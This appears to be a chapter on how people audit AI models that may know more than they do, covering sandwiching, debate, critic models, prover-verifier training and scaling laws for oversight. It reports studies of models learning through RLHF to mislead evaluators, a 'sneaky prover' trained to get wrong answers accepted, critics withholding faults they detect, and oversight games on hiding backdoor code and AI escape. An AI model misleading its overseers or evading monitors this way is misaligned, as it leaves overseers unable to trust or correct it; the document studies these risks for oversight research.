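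Morrison's experiment varied knowledge of birds and Baer's removed subject knowledge, but neither varied both subject knowledge and knowledge of models. To compare the two, researchers could recruit birdwatchers and beginners, teach half of each group how image models fail, and show everyone the same sound and flawed explanations. If the lesson raised d′ only among the birdwatchers, knowledge of models would be useful mainly to people who already know the subject. If it lowered c in both groups and left d′ unchanged, the lesson would only have made people more suspicious.

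Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports only a rough prediction of which faults each auditor will catch. Mathematical training helped with arguments that assume their conclusion, so a careful reader without it will probably find only the most obvious errors of form. Subject knowledge should help most with errors of fact, and knowledge of models should help most with influences that the explanation leaves out. The table gives one example for each combination of auditor and fault, assuming the auditor has time to check and does so.

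| Auditor | Error of form | Error of fact | Influence missing from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader without special knowledge | Catches a total that doesn't match its column | Misses a true description that fits two species equally well | Misses a model's use of the background to identify a bird |
| Subject expert | Catches a proof that assumes its conclusion | Catches a false claim that asthma protects pneumonia patients | Misses a model's deference to a professor who happens to be right |
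| Person who knows how models fail | Catches an accuracy score inflated by leakage | Finds an invented legal case by looking it up, but misses a misread one | Suspects that a model is using the type of scanner |
| Person with both kinds of knowledge | Catches leakage hidden in a medical score calculated from the diagnosis | Checks a real citation and sees that the model has misread it | Suspects that a pneumonia model is using bone density to estimate age |

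In the last column, even the two auditors who know about models have only a suspicion. To confirm it, they would have to change the scanner label or the bone density and see whether the model's answer changed.

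## Auditing a model that knows more than its auditor

In the experiments so far, someone always knew what the fault was, because researchers had planted it, specialists had identified it or a test such as a biopsy had revealed it. A model that knows more than all of its auditors might make mistakes that none of them would recognise. By extension from the experiments, if laypeople miss faults that physicians catch, physicians may miss faults that only a stronger model would catch.

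### From laypeople to physicians to models

This argument assumes that people who know more about a subject catch more faults in reasoning about it, and that they do so because of that knowledge. It also assumes that the gap between a physician and a stronger model resembles the gap between a layperson and a physician, and that the stronger model's mistakes lie mostly beyond what the physician knows.

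There is good evidence that more knowledgeable people catch more faults. The radiologists in Gaube's study told right advice from wrong better than other doctors did, and the Loughborough mathematicians caught more flawed proofs than the students did. The comparison of laypeople with physicians in the skin study by Xu and colleagues isn't good evidence for this, because the two groups did different tasks and the physicians had little accuracy to lose.

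Knowledge explains only part of that advantage. The Loughborough students probably knew enough mathematics to find the errors but didn't apply it. If experts succeed largely because they have practice in checking, physicians keep that part of their advantage when a model knows more than they do. They can still ask which findings a diagnosis leaves unexplained, or notice that a reason fits two diseases equally well. A layperson usually can't do either, so the difference between laypeople and physicians probably overstates what physicians lose against such a model.

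A layperson's gap in knowledge also differs in kind from a physician's. A layperson may not know what counts as evidence of melanoma. A physician reading a model's case for a rare disease may never have seen a patient with it, but can read about it and order a confirming test. The physician's position is closer to that of an internist reading a radiologist's report, and Gaube's internists and emergency doctors could still tell right advice from wrong to some extent. A physician would be more like a layperson if the model relied on a sign that medicine has not described. Tschandl's network came close to doing this when it used the sun-damaged skin around a growth, but medical students learned to use that sign once someone had pointed it out.

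The premise about where the mistakes lie is the hardest to test. A model that is better than physicians on average can still make errors that a student would notice, so average performance doesn't establish the premise. Experiments graded by experts can't establish it either, because the graders would mark faulty reasoning as sound if they couldn't recognise the fault. To find such faults, researchers need an independent check, such as a biopsy, the later course of an illness or a formal proof.

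### Doctors who are less accurate than the model

Some doctors are already in this position. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses and challenge one another. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that the doctor or AI system works through each case in steps, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order, and gives a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals information on request.

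MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases. General physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and the internet and in 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The reference material seems to have raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between unaided physicians and the system. In the earlier study by Jin and colleagues, physicians with references answered 95% of image questions correctly, but those questions were multiple choice, and it's much easier to look up five named diseases than to work out which disease to look up.

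However, differences in knowledge explain only part of the gap. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 points. It organised how the models questioned, tested and argued, but added no medical knowledge. Physicians might also do better if they worked through cases in this structured way.

The comparison also doesn't show that the system outperforms the best human experts. 박 reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, not to the general doctors in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation doesn't establish any effect on patients, although Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

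The gap was smaller in a different comparison using emergency cases, where an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Even a modest gap changes what a doctor should conclude from disagreeing with the model.

### What a disagreement is worth

Consider a question with two possible answers, such as whether a growth is malignant. The auditor, working alone, is right with probability a, and the model with probability m. Suppose their errors are independent, so the auditor does no worse than usual on the cases the model gets wrong.

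When the model is wrong, the auditor disagrees with it only by being right. An auditor who is right 70% of the time therefore disagrees with 70% of the model's errors, however good the model is. But the same auditor also disagrees with 30% of the model's right answers, and a better model gives more of those. When the two disagree, the chance that the model is right is

P(model right | disagree) = m(1 − a) / [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)a]

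For a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The table shows how this percentage changes with the model's accuracy for an auditor who answers 1,000 questions and gets 70% of them right.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements when the model is wrong | Disagreements when the model is right | Model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 280 | 180 | 39% |
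| 80% | 140 | 240 | 63% |
| 95% | 35 | 285 | 89% |
| 99% | 7 | 297 | 98% |

An auditor who overrides the model at every disagreement ends up with their own answers, so they are right 70% of the time however accurate the model is. Sending each disagreement to a reliable second reviewer would avoid this loss of accuracy, but the reviewer would have to examine about nine cases to find one error by the 95%-accurate model, compared with fewer than three for the 80%-accurate model.

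Acting on a disagreement can still be justified when the stakes are high. With the 95%-accurate model, the auditor raises about eight needless objections for every error caught. If the model calls a growth harmless and the auditor suspects cancer, eight unnecessary biopsies may be justified to find one cancer.

If missing an error and objecting wrongly are equally bad, though, the auditor should object less as the model improves. This auditor has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.05 and a threshold (c) of zero. The best threshold is 1.32 for the 80%-accurate model and 2.81 for the 95%-accurate one. At those thresholds, the auditor would object to 21% of the first model's errors and only 1% of the second's. Letting 99% of the second model's errors through would be the best use of the auditor's limited skill, though it might look like automation bias to an observer.

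In practice, errors are seldom independent, because a blurred film is hard for both a radiologist and a model to read. If an auditor who is right 70% of the time overall were right on only 40% of the cases that the 95%-accurate model gets wrong, the auditor would miss more of the model's errors than if their errors were independent. The model would then be right in 93% of their disagreements.

When a question has many possible answers, the auditor and the model can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a physician with 36% accuracy and a system with 83% accuracy diagnose the same difficult cases, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong diagnosis. They would disagree in about 70% of cases. The system would be right in 76% of those disagreements, the physician in 9%, and neither in 15%. The physician would therefore have little reason to replace the system's diagnosis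 with their own. But because the system would be wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements, they would have a fair reason to order another test before treating the patient.

### Finding a specific fault

An auditor needs better evidence than a difference of opinion to override a strong model. When a model is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of any given answer. To conclude that an answer is probably wrong, the auditor needs evidence that occurs more than 19 times as often with wrong answers as with right ones. Disagreement alone occurs only 2.3 times as often, with 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones.

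A specific fault can be much stronger evidence against an answer, but only if the answer depends on it. Jin and colleagues' physicians found flaws in the rationales behind about 60 of GPT-4V's right answers, while the model gave only 38 wrong answers. Even if all 38 wrong answers also had flawed rationales, about 61% of the answers with flawed rationales would still have been right. But if a model diagnoses pneumonia solely because of an opacity that isn't on the film, an auditor who sees that the opacity is missing can reasonably set the diagnosis aside, even if the model is usually right.

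Experts can also mistake a widely held belief for knowledge that contradicts the model. Computer scientists have long studied how quickly two n × n matrices can be multiplied. The best possible method takes roughly n^ω steps, and the method taught in school shows only that ω is at most 3. Many experts were extremely confident that ω was 2, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

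An expert who had rejected that proof because of its surprising conclusion would have been wrong. The belief that ω was 2 was an informed guess, so nobody could use it to object to a particular step. By contrast, a doctor can point to evidence against a false claim about asthma and pneumonia.

### Sandwiching

To measure how well people audit a model that knows more than they do, researchers need a way to tell which answers are right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then score the results.

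*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a research programme. Each time the experts find failures, the researchers change the method and try again. They aim for a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, across many tasks, without learning from the experts' scores. Such a method might also work for a model that no expert can score.

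Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could question a chatbot but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another answered 100 questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

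People who questioned the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The first comparison is more informative for auditing because participants who copied all the chatbot's answers would only have matched its score. To beat it by 10 points, they must have ended with the right answer where the chatbot alone was wrong on at least 10 of every 100 questions asked. The chatbot may have corrected some of those answers itself during the conversation, so the participants did not necessarily find each error.

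The sample was also very small. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did much better than the others without help (84% compared with 57% on the exam questions, and 89% compared with 49% on the stories). The exclusions make sense, because people who outperform the model can't serve as the less knowledgeable auditors the design requires, but they leave four people per task. The story questions are also a weak test of subject knowledge, since those participants mainly lacked time to read.

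Questions written by specialists, such as those in GPQA, suit sandwiching better. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, and its writers aimed for questions that outsiders could not easily answer even with a web search. A historian auditing a model's answer to a GPQA chemistry question lacks the relevant knowledge, while a chemist can tell whether the answer is right.

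This design fails when the model knows more than the experts who wrote the answer key. If the model disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, and the experts may not be able to tell. Researchers can avoid this by using cases whose answers don't depend on an expert's opinion. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 cases with published diagnoses, and the system missed about 52. Researchers could show general physicians the system's reasoning in every case and count how many of the errors the physicians catch and how many correct diagnoses they reject. The existing comparison didn't measure this, because it had physicians compete with the AI instead of auditing it.

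### Training that makes errors harder to see

A model can become harder to audit without learning anything new about a subject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. If judges overlook an error when an answer sounds convincing, training rewards that answer despite the error.

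Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a story was correct. RLHF did not improve the models' performance on these tasks, but it raised the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they judged correct, by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Wen and colleagues call this effect unintended sophistry because nobody had set out to make the models misleading.

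The evaluators knew just as much about programming when they judged the trained model, so the result probably came from errors that were harder to see or answers that gave them fewer reasons to apply what they knew. More time might have helped, because evaluators who can run a program on enough test cases don't have to rely on how convincing it looks.

The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models more on problems whose answers software can check. This training doesn't reward a program that looks correct but fails its tests. But much medical and legal advice can't be checked this way, so developers still need human judgment or a substitute for it. In Xu and colleagues' later experiment, written rationales also made laypeople accept more wrong diagnoses, although that study did not vary how the model was trained.

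### Checking an answer you could not have found

An auditor doesn't always need to know as much as the model, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct.

This can also hold for research. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose linking towns A and B costs 2, linking B and C costs 3, and linking A and C costs 4. The cheapest network uses the first two links and costs 5. To check it, someone can add the unused link, which creates a loop, and see whether removing a different link would save money. It would not, because the unused link is the most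 expensive.

For large networks, the difficulty is finding the tree quickly. An algorithm runs in linear time if its number of steps grows at most in proportion to the network's size. Researchers already had an algorithm that came extremely close, and another that achieved linear time by making random choices. Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that nobody had found one that did so without randomness. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

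The main ideas of the new algorithm came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Khanna and his coauthors put it. They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Simplifying a proof also helps check it, because a person who has misunderstood a step will usually struggle to rewrite it.

The three researchers could verify something that specialists had failed to find for decades. Unlike most auditors, they had a complete proof, which contains all the grounds for its conclusion, so a reader who confirms every step doesn't need to know how the model came up with it. They also had the training to follow the argument. The Loughborough students were given complete proofs too, but they judged them no more accurately than chance.

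Even specialists can't always follow a model's proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She found the construction bizarre, much of the text unclear and the citations often irrelevant.

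These would be reasonable grounds for suspicion in a paper by a human mathematician, but the proof is correct. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, whether or not a specialist can understand the paper. Only some of the 372 results had a Lean version at the time, and Aaronson wrote that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. If a result had no Lean version, a specialist who couldn't follow the argument had little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

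Outside mathematics, an explanation rarely contains everything needed to check the answer. A physician may need a biopsy to confirm a rare disease, and has to think of every alternative to rule them all out. Kayser's film of bleeding in the lungs posed this problem. Checking that a diagnosis is the best available can therefore be almost as hard as making it.

### Simple mistakes by strong models

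A stronger model may still make mistakes that an ordinary physician can catch. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (April 2026) reported a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. The models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at generating a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. A physician who is less accurate than the models at final diagnosis might still notice that a model's list omits a common disease.

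An auditor's knowledge remains useful as long as models make such mistakes, but the simple mistakes may disappear first as models improve. In the invented example below, an auditor catches 70% of simple mistakes and 10% of mistakes that require more advanced knowledge to detect.

| Per 100 answers | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple errors | 12 | 1 |
| Errors that need advanced knowledge | 8 | 4 |
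| Errors the auditor catches | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Share of errors caught | 46% | 22% |
| Errors the auditor misses | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The auditor is equally skilled with both models but catches less than half as large a share of the later model's errors. Fewer errors still get through, because the later model makes so few. The argument from laypeople to physicians to models therefore concerns how much protection the auditor adds, not whether a stronger model would leave patients worse off. That would happen only if the remaining errors were more harmful or people used the model for riskier decisions.

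A minor flaw in a proof can also mislead the auditor. Aaronson complains that critics have declared AI proofs false because of unused Lean code or small differences between the Lean and written versions. Unused code doesn't matter because the proof doesn't depend on it, but a difference between the versions does matter if it changes what the theorem states.

### Asking the model questions

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had an advantage over a doctor looking at a fixed heatmap, because they could ask the model to explain its answers. An auditor can ask for a definition or for evidence against the answer, or repeat a question several times. Contradictions between the replies are errors of form, which a person can sometimes notice without knowing the subject.

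Asking the same question repeatedly works best when the model's answers are inconsistent. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a two-option question 60% of the time. If the auditor asks three times and the replies are independent, they will differ 72% of the time. If the model is wrong 98% of the time, they will differ only 6% of the time. A model that has firmly learned something false will therefore usually pass this test.

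Useful questions also depend on what the auditor already knows. Moshkovitz asked Astra to state reasonable completeness and soundness claims for one part of the unique games proof. Completeness guarantees that a construction accepts what it should, and soundness guarantees that it rejects what it should. Astra assembled the claims from statements scattered throughout the paper. Someone outside the field could have asked for a summary, but would probably not have known that the proof needed these guarantees or whether Astra's versions were strong enough.

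An auditor who doesn't know what to ask could have another model look for objections, as in debate and critique. The auditor would then have to judge whether the objections were sound.

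## Methods that let an auditor catch more than they know

An auditor can sometimes judge an objection that they would never have thought of. In an invented case, a man comes to hospital with chest pain. He already takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an irregular heartbeat. A model advises against scanning his lungs for a clot and gives four reasons:

1. Apixaban is the right treatment for his heart condition.
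2. His symptoms and history suggest a low risk of a clot in the lungs.
3. His D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots, is normal.
4. In low-risk patients, a normal D-dimer rules out a clot in the lungs.

Each statement is acceptable on its own, but together they don't support the advice. Drugs like apixaban can lower D-dimer even when there is a clot, and the rule in the last statement comes from studies of patients who were not taking these drugs. A lung specialist would probably see the problem, while a medical student might miss it but could follow the objection once someone else raised it.

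### Debate between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and try to rebut each other. The auditor reads the exchange and picks a side. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so debate should reveal hidden faults and supply facts that the auditor lacks. The auditor still has to apply those facts.

In the chest pain case, the debater arguing for a scan would point out that apixaban can lower D-dimer. The opponent might reply that apixaban also prevents clots, so the man is unlikely to have one. Both claims are true. The auditor doesn't need to have known either beforehand, but has to see that the reply gives a new reason for skipping the scan and doesn't support the argument based on the blood test. If the opponent denied that apixaban affects the test, the auditor would need a source to check, such as a clinical guideline, and enough knowledge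 to understand it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one statement, which was true half the time. That group became more confident but no more accurate (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

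The comparison is inconclusive. The debate group started ten points below the other group, probably by chance, so part of its gain may be a return towards the average. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 24, based on group sizes of roughly 92 and 80 inferred from the published percentages. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit.

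Judges did much better in earlier experiments where the debaters had evidence that the judges could trust. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of sandwiching, with questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotes. The first study used GPT-4 and human debaters, mostly from a university debate team. The second used GPT-4-Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

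| Debaters and topic | Judges' accuracy with a debate | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, hidden story | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden story | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, little-known science | 58% | 49% |

In the second row, debate had no advantage because GPT-4 rarely misled judges as a single adviser. When it argued for the wrong answer, it fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. Debate therefore seems most useful when a single adviser would be persuasive enough to mislead people. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, whose accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers became more persuasive.

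The verified quotes probably helped the judges a great deal. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story. In these debates, 67% of the judges' errors occurred because the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages, and 25% because the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In a medical debate, guidelines and test results could take the place of quotes, though an auditor may need training to tell whether a guideline covers the patient.

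The single adviser in these experiments was also unusually unreliable, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A hospital's model would give its best answer. If those answers are right 95% of the time, an auditor who accepts all of them will be more accurate than any group of judges in the table. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall benefit from assistance in two human studies. It also reported that no known experiment had shown human judges using debate or a similar method to be more accurate than people who just consulted a current model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't provide that comparison, since its adviser also defended an assigned answer.

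Debate may also be least helpful to the auditors who most need correcting. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs, but by 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests why an auditor's own knowledge still matters. When people were unsure of an answer, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth. Confidence alone did not protect people, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

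Pooling judges' votes can make up for some of these weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues did this and gave confident votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

### Critiques written by a model

A critic model reads an answer and lists possible faults, and the auditor decides which of them are real. Like debate, this can reveal a fault and supply a fact the auditor lacked, but nobody defends the answer against a bad objection.

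Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with up to eight critiques from a model. Their objections were valid about as often with the critiques (71%) as without them (73%). But they raised more objections in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

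McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on computer code. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and paid reviewers looked for them. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked domain knowledge, for instance about a particular Python library.

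CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent and trivial bugs than the reviewers did. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted or edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. So the reviewers helped by rejecting bad objections, even though CriticGPT was better at finding real bugs.

In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques did so for 6% of the answers rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out as suspicious, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much the critiques helped reviewers find faults.

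An auditor needs less knowledge to judge an objection than to think of it, but still needs some. Suppose a critic reviews 100 medical arguments, of which 20 are flawed. It identifies the real fault in 16 of those and invents a fault in 40 of the 80 sound ones. An auditor who accepts every objection rejects 40 sound arguments, while one who judges 80% of the objections correctly rejects only 8 and still catches about 13 of the flawed ones.

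For the chest pain argument, the critic might object that apixaban can lower D-dimer, that the laboratory should repeat the test, and that the argument ignores the man's age. An auditor with no medical knowledge can't tell which objection matters. Repeating the test would not remove the drug's effect, and age tends to raise D-dimer, so it would not explain a falsely normal result. The auditor has to know or look up the relevant facts for each objection.

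Even experts find it hard to check an AI's evaluation of someone else's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI panel that rated teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a fairly cautious threshold (c) of 0.7. They seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings for 21% of the wrong outputs and 17% of the right ones. Auditors can therefore leave a decision unchanged even when a critique includes the fact they were missing.

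Critics are especially likely to miss omissions. If the model's argument had left out the apixaban, a critic that saw only the argument would have had no reason to mention it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The test did not count false alarms, so it's unclear how many an auditor would have to read to benefit from all the systems.

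A critic may also fail to report a fault that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason to ask a critic for an overall verdict as well as a list of faults.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

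Developers can train the model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a small model as the verifier and a larger one as the prover. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover learned both a helpful role, which earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky role, which earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated the cycle so that the verifier could learn from the incorrect solutions it had accepted.

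The verifier is weaker than the prover, so the helpful prover can't rely on steps that only a strong model could follow. This is meant to make its solutions easier for people to check too. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

Both changes could occur if the solutions had only become more convincing. To tell whether people had become better at checking, researchers would need to compare how often people accepted the helpful prover's correct solutions and the sneaky prover's faked ones, with both written in the same style. The training could still be valuable, because a developer can release the helpful prover and keep the sneaky one for training. The training would then work against the effect that Wen and colleagues found, in which training on human approval made wrong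 answers harder to spot.

In the chest pain argument, a model with this training might instead state that a normal D-dimer rules out a clot in low-risk patients who take no anticoagulants. The fault would then be a contradiction between two lines of the text. The auditor would only need to know that apixaban is an anticoagulant, which a quick search would confirm.

The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are correct. Medicine has fewer such problems than mathematics or programming. A clear solution may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

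### Splitting an argument among specialists

If no single person knows enough to check an argument, several specialists can each check the part in their own field. This addresses the knowledge condition directly, but it can make a different condition fail, because a fault that involves two parts may not be visible in either one alone.

In the chest pain case, a heart specialist approves the apixaban, an emergency physician confirms the low risk, a laboratory specialist confirms the test result, and a lung specialist approves the D-dimer rule. The lung specialist knows that the rule doesn't hold for patients on apixaban, but doesn't know that this patient takes it. The heart specialist has seen the drug but not the test. All four approve their parts of the argument, even though together they know enough to reject it.

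Longer arguments have many more such gaps. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and any pair might conflict. If five specialists check a different two steps each, they cover only five of those pairs, and no one compares the steps in the other 40.

One remedy is for each specialist to write down the conditions under which their part holds. The lung specialist would note that the patient must not be taking blood thinners, and a coordinator would check this note against the medication list. The coordinator doesn't need to understand D-dimer, but must recognise apixaban as a blood thinner. The remedy also requires the lung specialist to remember to write down a condition that may seem too obvious to mention.

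There is little evidence from human studies on dividing an AI model's reasoning in this way. The closest is the experiment with financial auditors, which divided the work by type of error, not by subject. The specialised reviewers did worse, which suggests that reviewers can miss clues when checks are done separately.

Specialists can also help to measure how often a model is wrong, even when none of them knows the right answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts identify an option that is definitely incorrect. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't heart failure. Suppose each question has K options and the experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random. A model that has chosen a wrong option then has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having its answer ruled out, so

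model's accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of its answers ruled out

For example, if there are five possible diagnoses and experts rule out the model's answer in 50 of 1,000 cases, its accuracy is about 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. That means the model made about 200 errors, although the experts identified only 50. The estimate fails if the experts don't choose at random which wrong diagnosis to rule out. If they mostly rule out diagnoses that no competent model would choose, the model will look more accurate than it is. The method also counts only wrong answers, so it can't detect flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer.

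### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Debate and critique still leave a weaker party to judge a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success changes with the gap between them. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

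P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer) / 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the model is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9% of the time.

These ratings describe skill at a particular game, which may not match general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability before levelling off. The slope can differ between the two roles. In debate, judges with more general ability won more often, but general ability barely helped debaters. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability helped the model hiding the code more than the one looking for it.

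The researchers also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of each check's chance. Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. One direct check succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200-point gaps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together, so the chain does worse than the direct check. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one direct check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time.

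With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

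*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but at this gap it did barely better than chance. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games.

All the players were models, so these percentages are not estimates for doctors or other human auditors. Nobody has measured a physician's rating in such a game, and many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Models can also respond to debate differently from people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat direct answers from those judges unless the debaters had information the judges lacked. In their own tests, debate raised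 the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The general design lesson from Engels and colleagues is that a good method should favour the overseer from the start and give the overseen model little to gain from being more capable.

### Proofs that software checks

Machine-checked proof comes closest to that ideal. A program checks that every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so the auditor doesn't have to find faults in the steps or even follow them. A more capable model can write a longer or stranger proof, but that doesn't help it get an invalid step past the checker.

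For example, Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper proving the unique games conjecture impossible to read without AI help. But the proof has a Lean version, so mathematicians can rely on it without understanding how it works.

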